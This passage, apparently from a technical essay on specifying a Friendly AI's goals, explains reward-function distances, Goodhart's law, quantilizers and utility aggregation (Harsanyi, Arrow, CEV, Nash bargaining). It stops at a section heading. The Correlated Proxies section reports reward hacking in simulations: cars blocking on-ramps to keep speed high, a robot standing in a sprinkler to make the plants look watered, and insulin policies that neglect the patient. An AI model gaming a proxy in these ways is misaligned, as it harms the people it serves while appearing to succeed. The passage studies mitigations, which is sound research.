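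A finite list gives even less assurance about errors of fact. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a counterexample in which the conditions that guarantee a nontrivial unhackable reward do not guarantee an equally safe but inaccurate model of the world. The paper then relaxes its definition by a tolerance ε and derives a planning horizon over which an AI with an inaccurate model stays within that tolerance. For rewards, Skalse and colleagues suggest counting a reversal only if it lowers the true reward by more than some ε, which makes the condition a matter of degree.

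### Measuring the distance between reward functions

A tolerance needs a measure of how far apart two functions are. Subtracting their numbers would be misleading, because a function and its double give identical advice. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first removes differences known as potential shaping. If R(s, a, s′) is the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in s′, shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ assigns a number to each state and γ, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. Over an endless run, these additions cancel except for a term that depends on the starting state, so they do not affect which policy is best. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted functions over a chosen spread of transitions and sets

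D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The result lies between 0, for functions that agree up to shaping and scale, and 1, for exact opposites.

In an example with three equally weighted outcomes, H rates the best, middle and worst at 1, 0.4 and 0. A cautious AI rates them at 1, 0.7 and 0, and a reckless one at 1, 0.1 and 0. The same correlation formula puts the cautious AI at a distance of 0.17 from H and the reckless one at 0.16. Either AI can lower H's expected utility by as much as 0.3 in a single choice between lotteries. The distance indicates roughly how much is at stake, but not whether the AI errs towards caution or risk.

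A small distance is useful because it limits regret, the value lost by choosing a policy with the wrong reward function. For EPIC, the regret of the policy that is best by R_B, as measured by R_A, is at most

16 K ‖R_A‖ D / (1 − γ).

Here ‖R_A‖ measures the size of R_A, and K measures how well the chosen distribution of transitions covers what the two optimal policies do. With γ = 0.95 and K at its smallest possible value of 1, the bound is 320 times ‖R_A‖ times D. With a uniform distribution over 32 states and 4 actions, K is at most 4,096. At that limit, the distance D must be tiny for the bound to rule out much.

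Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, found a further weakness. The size of a reward function can be large even when the best and worst policies are almost equally good, so a regret that looks small beside ‖R_A‖ may be nearly everything there was to lose. STARC, for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances that avoids this. It removes every difference that has no effect on the ranking of policies, rescales what remains, and only then measures the distance d. A distance of 0 means exactly that two functions rank all policies alike. If an AI moves from any policy to another that R_2 rates at least as highly, the loss by R_1 is at most

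U × (best value by R_1 − worst value by R_1) × d,

for some constant U that depends on the environment. There is also a lower bound of the same form with a smaller constant, so a large distance means that some such move does serious damage. EPIC has no such lower bound, and Gleave and colleagues point out that none can hold in every environment. Where actions have no effect on what happens next, for example, even opposite goals may do no harm.

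Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in randomly generated environments with 32 states and 4 actions. EPIC's correlation with actual regret was 0.778, while a STARC distance reached 0.856, or 0.873 with a different way of measuring length. Larger environments require estimating these distances from samples, and the estimates can be far off. In a simulated robot arm, the true distance between two equivalent reward functions was 0, but the estimate was about 0.90 on a scale that runs to 2. The estimates still put five reward functions in the expected order, but they were too inaccurate to certify that a distance was below a small threshold.

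STARC distances, which range from 0 to 1, are easy to misread. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) puts unrelated reward functions about 0.5 apart. But if a STARC distance is half the ordinary distance between vectors of length 1, as the paper's description suggests, perpendicular vectors are about 0.71 apart.

A Friendliness condition could now read d(U_A, U_H) ≤ ε. This would limit the loss only to a fraction of the range from the worst possible policy to the best. If that range runs from extinction to a flourishing future, 1% of it may exceed anything now at stake in politics. Computing d requires U_H, which people rarely have outside a benchmark. The theorems also assume finitely many states and actions, which rules out the unlimited losses in the omitted-attribute theorem.

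### When a good correlation breaks down

Designers usually choose a proxy because it has correlated with what they want, but that is weak evidence about what happens under heavy optimisation. In the safety and liberty example, if the values of a under ordinary behaviour are spread evenly between 0 and 10, the correlation between ln a and U_H is 0.42. Yet an AI that maximises ln a drives U_H down without limit.

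Under Goodhart's law, a statistic tends to stop tracking a goal once somebody optimises the statistic. Write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ the discrepancy. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the outcome depends on how often ξ takes extreme values. If ξ follows a normal distribution, the law is very weak. If G and ξ are independent, normal and equally variable, each extra unit of M still brings half a unit of G on average. If ξ follows a power law with a thicker tail than that of G, the law becomes strong, and among the options with the highest M, a higher M goes with a lower G.

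*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the goal G and the discrepancy are independent. In one of its examples, G has an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the discrepancy tends to be larger where G is small. The discrepancy's density falls off as 1/x^b. Using the paper's formula, the expected value of G at a discrepancy of x works out to 2(η/x)^(b−1), where η is the smallest possible discrepancy. With η = 1 and x = 10, this is 0.2 for b = 2 and 0.02 for b = 3, both far below the average of 1 from a random choice. The thinner tail, b = 3, does more harm, so tail thickness alone does not determine how dangerous a proxy is.

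These results explain why a more capable AI can do worse with the same proxy. It searches more options and so finds more extreme ones. Whether that is harmful depends on how the proxy errs in cases that are rare or absent in the data, where designers have the least evidence.

### Optimising less, and staying near familiar behaviour

If the harm comes from extreme options, an AI could avoid them. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer (2016) starts with a base distribution of ordinary behaviour, ranks the options by the proxy, and chooses at random from the top fraction q. No option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of ordinary behaviour, however inaccurate the proxy is.

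In the example, the base distribution again spreads *a* evenly between 0 and 10, which gives an average U_H of 2.61. Choosing from the top 80% by *a* raises the average to 2.78, but choosing from the top half returns it to 2.61, and choosing from the top tenth lowers it to 1.25. The best fraction, q, depends on U_H, which the AI does not have.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, tie the amount of optimisation to the quality of the proxy. They call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r over the states and actions that a base policy visits, such as typical human driving. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. For any policy that does only things the base policy sometimes does, they prove that

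true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)).

The formula measures each gain relative to the base policy, in standard deviations, and χ² measures how much the new policy differs from the base policy in how often it visits each state and action. A designer can therefore optimise the proxy minus a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour. The penalty's weight is √(1 − r²) in units of the proxy's standard deviation, which is 0.6 when the correlation r is 0.8 and 0.14 when it is 0.99. If the right-hand side is positive, the true reward has risen, but the AI may not be able to make it positive.

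The penalty was tested in four simulations and on a language model. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was short commutes. Cars trained on the proxy alone blocked the on-ramps, which kept the motorway fast but left other drivers stuck. The pandemic proxy left out the political consequences of decisions, and the insulin proxy gave the price of insulin priority over the patient's health. In the fourth simulation, a tomato-watering robot could earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, which made all the plants appear watered. For the language model, a small model of human preferences served as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The table gives median true rewards, where higher is better.

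| Setting | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with best penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In every setting, optimising the proxy alone did worse than the base policy, while optimising it with the best penalty did better. The results also depended on the kind of penalty. Developers of chatbots usually penalise changes in the probabilities of individual actions. In the insulin simulation, a policy can give slightly less insulin at each step, which barely changes those probabilities, yet the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Penalising changes in the states reached prevents this. The two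 penalties are the same for a chatbot that gives a single reply, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for agents that work through many steps.

The table shows the best result over several penalty strengths, but picking that result and calculating r both require the true reward. The language model's "true" reward was only a larger proxy, which the researchers did not train on because enough optimisation could exploit it too. In the pandemic simulation, the penalty secured about a fifth of the improvement that training on the true reward achieved. The proof covers only behaviour that the base policy sometimes shows, so it offers no assurance about a superhuman AI whose value would come from doing things no human has done.

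## Adding up the utility functions of many people

A tolerance such as d(U_A, U_H) ≤ ε requires a single human utility function, so the aggregation rule F must first combine Ana's, Ben's and Chen's into one. The oldest proposal is to add them up. By the middle of the twentieth century, many economists had abandoned it because they saw no scientific way to compare one person's utility with another's. John Harsanyi's 1955 paper, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, begins with this criticism, then proves that a weighted sum follows from assumptions about risk and unanimity that don't seem to involve addition.

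### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem has four premises:

- Each person ranks lotteries by expected utility.
- The AI ranks lotteries by expected utility.
- The people and the AI all assign the same probabilities.
- The AI respects the Pareto condition for lotteries, in a strong form. If everyone finds L at least as good as M, so does the AI, and if somebody also strictly prefers L, so does the AI.

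Then there are positive weights w_1, ..., w_n and a constant c such that, for every outcome x,

U_A(x) = w_1 u_1(x) + ... + w_n u_n(x) + c.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, prove this for two people who are dividing fruit. The same steps work for Ana and Ben. Write (a, b) for an outcome worth a to Ana and b to Ben, and set U_A(0, 0) = 0. Now compare two coin tosses. The first gives (a, b) on heads and (0, 0) on tails. The second gives (a, 0) on heads and (0, b) on tails. Ana's expected utility is a/2 either way and Ben's is b/2, so both are indifferent, and the AI must be indifferent too:

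½ U_A(a, b) + ½ U_A(0, 0) = ½ U_A(a, 0) + ½ U_A(0, b).

Therefore U_A(a, b) = U_A(a, 0) + U_A(0, b), and the AI's utility splits into a part for Ana and a part for Ben.

The next step is to find Ana's part, U_A(a, 0). If a lies between 0 and 10, Ana is indifferent between (a, 0) and a lottery that yields (10, 0) with probability a/10 and (0, 0) otherwise. Ben gets 0 in every case, so he is indifferent too. The AI must again be indifferent, so U_A(a, 0) = (a/10) U_A(10, 0), which is a times a fixed weight w_Ana. The same reasoning gives Ben a weight, and the argument extends to more people one at a time.

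This version of the proof assumes that outcomes such as (a, 0), in which only one person gains, are available. The theorem holds without that assumption, but several sets of weights may then describe the same AI. This always happens when people outnumber outcomes.

### What each premise contributes

Assuming that people's preferences follow expected utility theory makes the differences within one person's column meaningful, and assuming the same of the AI's preferences allows the averaging in the coin tosses. The economist Peter Diamond objected to the second assumption in 1967. Suppose there is one dose of medicine and two patients with equal claims to it. An AI that adds up utilities would rate tossing a coin for the dose exactly as good as giving it to the first patient, but many people think the toss is fairer. An AI that therefore preferred the toss would violate the theory's independence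 axiom, under which mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery does not change which is better.

Someone who cares about equality will object to the comparison of the two coin tosses, because the first treats Ana and Ben alike however it lands, while the second guarantees that one of them goes without. The philosopher Greaves writes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that a belief that equality matters in itself is a principled reason to reject the Pareto condition for lotteries. One could keep the condition only for sure outcomes, but the AI would then sometimes refuse a gamble that everyone wanted. *Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism* points out that under the full condition with equal weights, a utility of 1 for each of two people is no better than 2 for one and 0 for the other.

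The strong form of the Pareto condition makes the weights positive. d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008) explain in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* that a weaker form, which requires only that the AI be indifferent when everyone is, allows zero or negative weights. An AI could then meet the theorem's conditions while ignoring Ana or working against her.

No real AI will satisfy the Pareto condition perfectly. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that if an AI violates unanimous preferences only by small amounts, its utility function is still close to some weighted sum of people's utility functions. The result does not help choose the weights.

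### The weights

With equal weights, the sums in the example are 10 + 0 + 4 = 14 for P, 6 + 5 + 5 = 16 for Q and 1 + 9 + 8 = 18 for R, so the AI chooses R. Tripling Ana's utilities changes none of her preferences, but the sums become 34 for P, 28 for Q and 20 for R. The AI now chooses P, which is Ana's favourite and the worst option for the other two people.

If we multiply Ana's numbers by w, the totals are 10w + 4 for P, 6w + 10 for Q and w + 17 for R. R is best when w is below 1.4, and P is best when w is above 1.5. Q, the compromise, is best only when w is between 1.4 and 1.5. Every positive value of w satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises, so the premises don't determine which of the three outcomes is best.

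Harsanyi's conclusion can look stronger than this because one can also state the theorem with a plain sum. That is possible only because each person's weight can be included in the scale of their utility function. For example, doubling u_Ana has the same effect as doubling w_Ana. Utilitarianism holds that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being, and Greaves accepts the criticism that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of it.

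d'Aspremont and Mongin derive equal weights from one more premise, anonymity: the AI's ranking stays the same when people swap utility numbers. If Ana has 10 and Ben 0, that is exactly as good as Ana having 0 and Ben 10. The premise is attractive for people whose utilities are already on a common scale, but it does not supply the scale. Applied to the table, anonymity favours R, and applied to the table with Ana's column tripled, it favours P.

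The economist Amartya Sen had earlier objected that nothing in Harsanyi's original set-up prevents the weights from changing when the utility functions change. A rule whose weights depend on the u_i is not the fixed sum that utilitarians had in mind. To exclude such rules, we have to consider how the AI would rank outcomes under many possible sets of utility functions, whereas Harsanyi considered only one set.

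An alternative is to admit that the weights are known only roughly. If reasonable people put w anywhere between 1 and 1.3, R beats both P and Q throughout that range, so w need not be known more precisely. If the range runs from 1 to 3, the order of every pair among P, Q and R depends on w. One person's preferences can also be vague. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) belongs to a line of work in which each individual has a set of utility functions and ranks two lotteries only when all the functions in the set agree. An AI built on such rankings avoids arbitrary weights but cannot rank some pairs of options.

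### Ways to fix the scales

Most proposals for a common scale standardise each person's utility function. The table compares several. Outcome T, in the fourth row, is an invented catastrophe that nobody would choose. It is worth 0 to Ana, −27 to Ben and −24 to Chen.

| Rule | P | Q | R | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the original numbers | 14 | 16 | 18 | R |
| Sum with Ana's scale tripled | 34 | 28 | 20 | P |
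| Each person's range set to 0–1 | 1.50 | 1.78 | 2.10 | R |
| The same, with T among the outcomes | 2.63 | 2.40 | 2.10 | P |
| Each person's standard deviation set to 1 | 3.88 | 4.56 | 5.43 | R |
| Utility of the worst-off person | 0 | 5 | 1 | Q |

Range scaling sets each person's worst outcome to 0 and best outcome to 1, so tripling Ana's numbers doesn't affect the result. The rule assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake between their best and worst outcomes, and its result depends heavily on which extreme outcomes are on the list. Adding T widens Ben's and Chen's ranges, so the differences between P, Q and R shrink on their scales but remain large on Ana's.

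In the forum post *Brief Question about FAI approaches*, Dolores proposed that an AI should maximise people's average utility on a bounded scale. A commenter objected that such a scale can give the same preference different weight in different people. Two people might have the same preferences, except that the second also strongly wants the Milky Way to contain an odd number of stars. If that wish takes up nine tenths of the second person's scale, everything else that person wants counts for a tenth as much as it does for the first. The commenter suggested calibrating the scale on a set of familiar outcomes instead of exotic extremes. Another participant suggested using market prices, assuming that people have equal means. Otherwise, the rich would outweigh the poor.

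Range scaling does not stop people from misreporting either. Suppose Ana claims to value P and Q at 1 each and R at 0. Q then scores 2.18 and R scores 2, so the AI chooses Q, and Ana gets 6 instead of 1.

Scaling each person's utilities to a standard deviation of 1, or equivalently a variance of 1, reduces the influence of a single extreme. This assumes that people's utilities vary equally over some stated distribution of outcomes. The table weights the four original outcomes equally, but dividing P into ten versions that differ only in trivial details would give P more influence on all three scales, whereas it would not affect range scaling.

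*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) uses a closely related method. Each stakeholder has a list of weights on the features of a transplant policy. The method scales each list, as a vector, to length 1, and then averages the lists. The paper notes that one could instead make the weights on each list add up to 1. Neither scaling misrepresents anyone's preferences, but the choice can change the average substantially. Suppose that one stakeholder cares about a single feature and another cares equally about four, including that one. With unit length, the average gives the shared feature three times the weight of each of the others. If each list adds up to 1, the ratio is five to one.

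In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng defends comparison between people by using the just perceivable increment of happiness as a unit, an idea he takes from the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth. If the smallest improvement that Ana can notice counts as 1, and the same holds for Ben, their gains can be measured on the same scale. But this scale measures happiness, which may not match the numbers that describe their choices between lotteries, and a person who makes finer distinctions would receive more weight.

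Harsanyi proposed a choice behind a veil of ignorance, in which an observer ranks outcomes without knowing which person they will be, with an equal chance of being each. With the original numbers, the observer's expected utility is 4.67 for P, 5.33 for Q and 6 for R. The philosopher John Rawls thought that people behind a suitable veil would choose the outcome that is best for whoever is worst off, which here is Q.

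The veil makes the choice impartial, but it does not supply a common scale. The observer must already have compared being Ana in P with being Ben in R before averaging the three columns. Hammond (2013), in *Extending the Original Position*, connects this problem with a criticism by the economist Prasanta Pattanaik and lets the observer choose the probability of becoming each person. An observer might be indifferent between being Ben in R for certain and a gamble with a 0.9 chance of being Ana in P and a 0.1 chance of being Ana in the status quo. If Ana's and Ben's status quos count as equally good, this indifference fixes a rate of exchange between their utilities. But different observers may name different probabilities, and an AI would need a reason to adopt one observer's answer.

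### Whether the numbers measure welfare

Even a perfect common scale would not answer an objection from Sen and the economist John Weymark. The u_i represent preferences over lotteries, while utilitarians want to maximise welfare, meaning how well people's lives go. If people prefer what is better for them, the two must rank outcomes in the same order, but the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes may differ.

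If welfare is, for example, the square root of each number in the table, total welfare is 5.16 for P, 6.92 for Q and 6.83 for R, so Q replaces R as the best outcome. An AI that maximises the sum of the original numbers would then be adding up squares of welfare. This gives extra weight to gains by people who are already well off, which few utilitarians would accept as utilitarianism.

Harsanyi replied that Sen's position was a matter of terminology. If the AI and the people all satisfy the premises, the AI must maximise a weighted sum of the people's utilities, whatever those utilities are called. An AI that added up the square roots of the utilities would sometimes reject an option that everyone preferred. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chen each faced a choice between 4 units of utility for certain and an even chance of 10 or 0. All three would gamble, because the gamble's expected utility is 5.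 But the expected total of the square roots is 6 for the certain option and 4.74 for the gamble, so the AI would choose the certain option.

Greaves defends Harsanyi on different grounds. She argues that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" were not precise enough to determine ratios between gains. In her view, there was no definite answer to whether the step from S to Q was 0.6 times the step from S to P, and measuring it by choices under risk was a legitimate way to supply one. Sen held that he could judge the sizes of gains by introspection, without reference to gambles. If people do have such a measure, Greaves's defense fails.

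The objection is weaker against a condition of the form U_A = F(u_1, ..., u_n), which is stated in terms of utility functions, not welfare. It still matters to anyone who wants to infer from that condition that the AI will be good for people.

### Arrow's theorem

A better-known result seems to rule out aggregation altogether. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn individual rankings of at least three options into one group ranking. He proved that no such rule, applied to every possible combination of rankings, meets all of these requirements:

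- The group ranking is complete and transitive, so it compares every pair and contains no cycles.
- The group ranking satisfies the Pareto condition.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.
- The group's ranking of x and y depends only on how individuals rank x and y. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Majority voting fails the first requirement. Suppose Ana ranks P above Q above R, Ben ranks Q above R above P, and Chen ranks R above P above Q. Majorities then prefer P to Q, Q to R and R to P.

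Harsanyi's sum avoids Arrow's impossibility result because it uses how much Ana gains from P compared with how much Ben loses, while Arrow's rules may use only the order in which people rank options. The sum is complete and transitive, respects unanimity, has no dictator, and ranks P and Q using only people's utilities for P and Q.

Knowing each person's attitude to gambles is not enough to escape Arrow's impossibility theorem. If there are only two options, Ana's utilities can be rescaled to make the difference between them any positive number. A group ranking that must not change when somebody rescales can therefore use only the direction of her preference, which is the information Arrow started with. Peitler and Schlag (2024) state a version of the impossibility for people who maximise expected utility in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*. Adding utilities requires letting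 the scale of each person's utilities affect the group ranking, which means making interpersonal comparisons.

Peitler and Schlag prefer to weaken independence. They borrow an example from the economist David Pearce, in which four of five kindergarten children prefer x to y because x gives each of them 1,001 toys and y gives each 1,000. The fifth child has a fatal illness, which y would cure. Under independence, the planner may consider only x and y. If the planner may also consider how each child would rank their own death, the extra toy is a tiny part of each child's scale, and the planner chooses y.

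Arrow's demand can be separated into two parts. The first excludes preferences about unavailable options, and the second requires that removing an option from the menu leave the ranking of the rest unchanged. Weakening either part, while keeping expected utility, the strong Pareto condition and anonymity, leads to adding up people's utilities after scaling each person's to run from 0 to 1. The scale covers every possible outcome if the first part is weakened, but only the current menu if the second is.

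Both versions are awkward for a powerful AI. When the menu contains only P and Q, each person gives 1 to their favourite and 0 to the other, so the rule becomes a majority vote and Q wins by two to one however strongly Ana feels. When the range covers all possible outcomes, somebody must decide which catastrophes and paradises count as possible, and the table shows that adding a single outcome can reverse the choice.

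In *Aligned with Whom?*, the economists Korinek and Balwit (2022) respond to Arrow's theorem by giving up completeness. They call an AI socially aligned if it never contradicts comparisons society generally agrees on, and they count near-universal agreement, so that a small minority cannot block a ban on discrimination. They also remark that even a plain sum of utilities may lead to an outcome that is worse for everyone. This can happen when people disagree about the facts, but not with positive weights, a fixed group and shared probabilities, because any outcome that is better for everyone then has a larger sum.

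### When people disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's proof assumes that everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* notes that real decisions often involve uncertainty without known probabilities, and that when people do estimate probabilities, their estimates often differ. The aggregation rule then has to combine people's beliefs as well as their utilities.

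The obvious procedure is to average people's probabilities, separately add their utilities, and maximise the resulting expected utility. In 1979 the economists Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved that no procedure of this kind can respect unanimous preferences for every combination of beliefs and utilities, unless one person dictates. Philippe Mongin found in 1995 that the problem remains even if probabilities and utilities are not combined separately. As Peitler and Schlag summarise his result, a group's preferences cannot both satisfy the Pareto condition, which requires respecting unanimous preferences, and maximise expected utility with a single set of probabilities. This applies even to a single combination of beliefs and tastes, provided they differ enough between people.

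Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, illustrate the conflict with the example of a cake. Alice and Bob own a robot that will either divide the cake equally or give all of it to one of them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares what colour it is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot's policy is to give the cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer this policy to an equal split, which gives each of them 20.

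No AI that maximises a sum with fixed weights will follow that policy. The colour affects neither person's utility, so such an AI has the same best actions whatever colour it sees. It could give a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob only if both actions were best, which would require equal weights. But with equal weights, dividing the cake equally scores 20, while giving it all to one person scores 15. The AI will therefore follow a policy that at least one owner likes less, and for a wide range of weights it will divide the cake equally, which both like less.

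Some theorists resolve the conflict by weakening expected utility for the group, while others weaken the Pareto condition. The second approach draws on an argument by Mongin and d'Aspremont, reported by Greaves, that people have authority over their own tastes but their beliefs about the world don't deserve the same deference. Alice and Bob, for instance, agree on the policy only because at least one of them is badly wrong about the cake.

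### Weights that move towards the better predictor

The AI researcher Andrew Critch kept the Pareto condition and let the weights change. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, first derived the rule, and Critch and Russell restated it for any AI that remembers everything it has observed. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one owner without being worse for another. Each owner judges policies by his or her own beliefs. A policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when, for some starting weights w_j, the AI at each step maximises

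Σ_j w_j × P_j(observations so far, given the AI's actions) × E_j[u_j].

P_j and E_j are the probability and the expected utility according to person j. The AI uses Alice's own beliefs to judge what is good for her, and her weight grows relative to Bob's whenever she assigned a higher probability than he did to what happened.

Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red. Their weights are then in the ratio 0.9 to 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while dividing it equally scores 20, so the AI gives it all to her. If each had been only 60% confident, giving Alice the whole cake would have scored 18, and the AI would have divided it. When people share all their beliefs, the ratio never changes and the formula becomes Harsanyi's sum.

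In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) tested the rule on a simulated frozen lake with two goals, one for each owner. The first owner believed that every move would succeed, and the second that each would fail with probability 0.2. In a world where moves always succeeded, the AI at first headed for the second owner's goal. It turned towards the first owner's after eight successes in a row, which the second owner had given a probability of only 0.8^8, or about 0.17. In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed. The first owner had considered that impossible, so that owner's weight fell to zero and could never recover.

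Small differences in prediction also accumulate. If Alice gives each new observation twice the probability that Bob does, ten observations multiply the ratio of her weight to Bob's by 1,024. In a formula for Friendly AI, people with mistaken views about physics or history could lose almost all influence over unrelated matters. They would have agreed to this in advance, but only because they expected to win. Desai and colleagues also measured what the losing owner expected from the AI over time. The estimate dropped sharply once the AI changed direction, when an owner would be most tempted to withdraw.

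The theorem assumes that the owners know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Critch and Russell call this assumption critical, because people would normally reconsider their beliefs on learning that others disagree. They had in mind parties such as two nations deciding whether to share a powerful AI or race to build separate ones. A policy that each side expects to benefit from could make sharing more attractive.

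Living humans have not negotiated over a Friendly AI in this way, and a superhuman AI would probably have better information than any of them. The AI could combine their utilities with fixed weights and use its own probabilities. If it thought red and green equally likely, it would value the bet at 15 each for Alice and Bob and equal halves at 20 each, so it would divide the cake equally. It would estimate that both were better off, although both would have voted for the bet.

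## Unanimity, bargaining and separate worlds instead of a sum

A weighted sum requires a way to weigh one person's gains against another's, and Harsanyi's premises do not supply one. Some formulas are designed to avoid this problem by having the AI act only on what people agree on or imitate a fair bargain. Others limit the harm the AI may do to anyone, or give people separate worlds so that nobody has to compromise. Most still require comparisons between people at some point, or a decision about what happens when agreement fails.

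### Acting only where wishes cohere

In Yudkowsky's 2004 paper on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the AI acts only where people's extrapolated wishes cohere. Coherence rises as more people actively agree, and as their feelings grow stronger or their views more settled. It falls as more people disagree, though by less if their opposition is "muddled", meaning self-contradictory. A minor, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might therefore lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%.

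The rule also favours caution. Blocking agreement should be easier than creating it, and preventing something takes less agreement than steering humanity into one specific future. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot grasp. An AI then probably has reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes, though it may have no reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now.

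Yudkowsky gave no formula, but a simple one captures much of this. To decide whether the AI should move from outcome x to outcome y, add up what the gainers gain and subtract k times what the losers lose:

C(x → y) = (total gains) − k × (total losses).

The AI makes the move only if C exceeds a threshold, which is higher when y is something specific that people would have to live with. With k = 1 and a threshold of zero, the rule is an equally weighted sum. As k grows, the losers' objections count for more, until a single loser can block any move and only the Pareto condition is left. In the 60% and 10% case, the minority can block the majority if each of its members cares more than six times as much as each majority member when k = 1, or more than three times as much when k = 2.

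In the running example, when the AI moves from P to Q, Ben and Chen together gain 6 and Ana loses 4, so with a threshold of zero the move passes if k is below 1.5. Moving from Q to R (gains of 7, a loss of 5) passes if k is below 1.4. At k = 2, no move among P, Q and R passes in either direction, so the rule, like unanimity, implies that the AI should leave S but gives it no basis for choosing among the other three.

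The formula does not avoid interpersonal comparison either. If we triple Ana's numbers, moving from Q to P brings a gain of 12 and a loss of 6, so Ana's favourite now wins whenever k is below 2. An exact version would also need measures of how muddled and how unpredictable a wish is, and how hard it would be to explain to the person's present self. Yudkowsky called these quantities ad hoc and expected to replace them.

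In the 2004 design, if people's extrapolated wishes are too chaotic, the AI leaves the question pending and calls a programmer, suspends itself, or shuts down in an orderly way. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later article on the explanatory website Arbital, has the AI ignore matters on which people fail to agree. It would stop a rogue AI from turning people into paperclips, but would not interfere with their choice of pizza toppings. If people's extrapolated wishes agree on nothing, the designers have probably defined extrapolation badly.

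Leaving people alone works for pizza because each person can order a different one. P, Q and R are futures that all three people share, so leaving the matter alone results in S, which everyone likes less than Q or R. For shared choices, Arbital uses the example of two people who want juice when the helper can bring only one kind. If they don't both like any kind, the helper should find one that one person likes and the other can tolerate, and toss a coin to decide who gets their way. This is sensible for juice, but someone must still decide which options enter the draw and with what probabilities.

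Later in the same 2004 paper, Yudkowsky partly withdrew the rule. He now distinguished the process that programmers first set running from the arrangements people might later want to live under. He thought the initial process should let people replace it with something better, but if every change to the rules requires a compromise, people can hardly ever remove that requirement. He therefore suggested that a sufficiently strong win might rewrite the process entirely, and he moved the rules about coherence to the later arrangements. Those rules could return to the initial process only if they did not obstruct such improvements. The paper does not specify how strong a win must be, so CEV is left without a definite aggregation rule.

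### The worst-off person and the Nash product

Maximin, the rule that Rawls favoured, chooses the option in which the worst-off person has the highest utility, which here is Q. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) lists it beside the plain sum as a standard objective for a robot with several users. Maximin needs no weights, but it does need a common scale to identify who is worst off. If we multiply Ana's numbers by ten, the lowest utility becomes 8 in R but stays at 5 in Q, so maximin would then choose R. Gains to anyone other than the worst-off person also don't count, so maximin ranks 5.1 for each person above 5 for one person and 1,000 for each of the others.

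The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule in 1950 that does without a common scale. Let d_i be the utility that person i gets if bargaining fails. Among the outcomes that leave nobody below d_i, choose the one that maximises

(u_1 − d_1) × (u_2 − d_2) × ... × (u_n − d_n).

If bargaining failure means the status quo, each d_i is 0 here. The products are 10 × 0 × 4 = 0 for P, 6 × 5 × 5 = 150 for Q and 1 × 9 × 8 = 72 for R, so the rule picks Q. Tripling Ana's numbers triples every product, so the rule still picks Q. Adding a constant to her numbers has no effect, because it cancels when we subtract d_i. The rule compares proportions instead of amounts. Moving from Q to R raises Ben's gain by 80% and Chen's by 60% but cuts Ana's to a sixth, which multiplies the product by 1.8 × 1.6 × 1/6 = 0.48.

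The Nash rule respects unanimous preferences without being a weighted sum. This is consistent with Harsanyi's theorem because the theorem assumes that the AI ranks lotteries by expected utility, and an AI using the Nash rule does not. A lottery with a 0.68 chance of Q and a 0.32 chance of R gives Ana, Ben and Chen expected utilities of 4.4, 6.28 and 5.96. Their product is about 165, higher than for Q or R alone, so the AI prefers the lottery to either outcome. An expected-utility maximiser can never strictly prefer a lottery to both of its possible outcomes. If the lottery produces R, an AI that applied the formula again would want to switch to Q, so it must commit to the result in advance.

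### How the baseline decides the bargain

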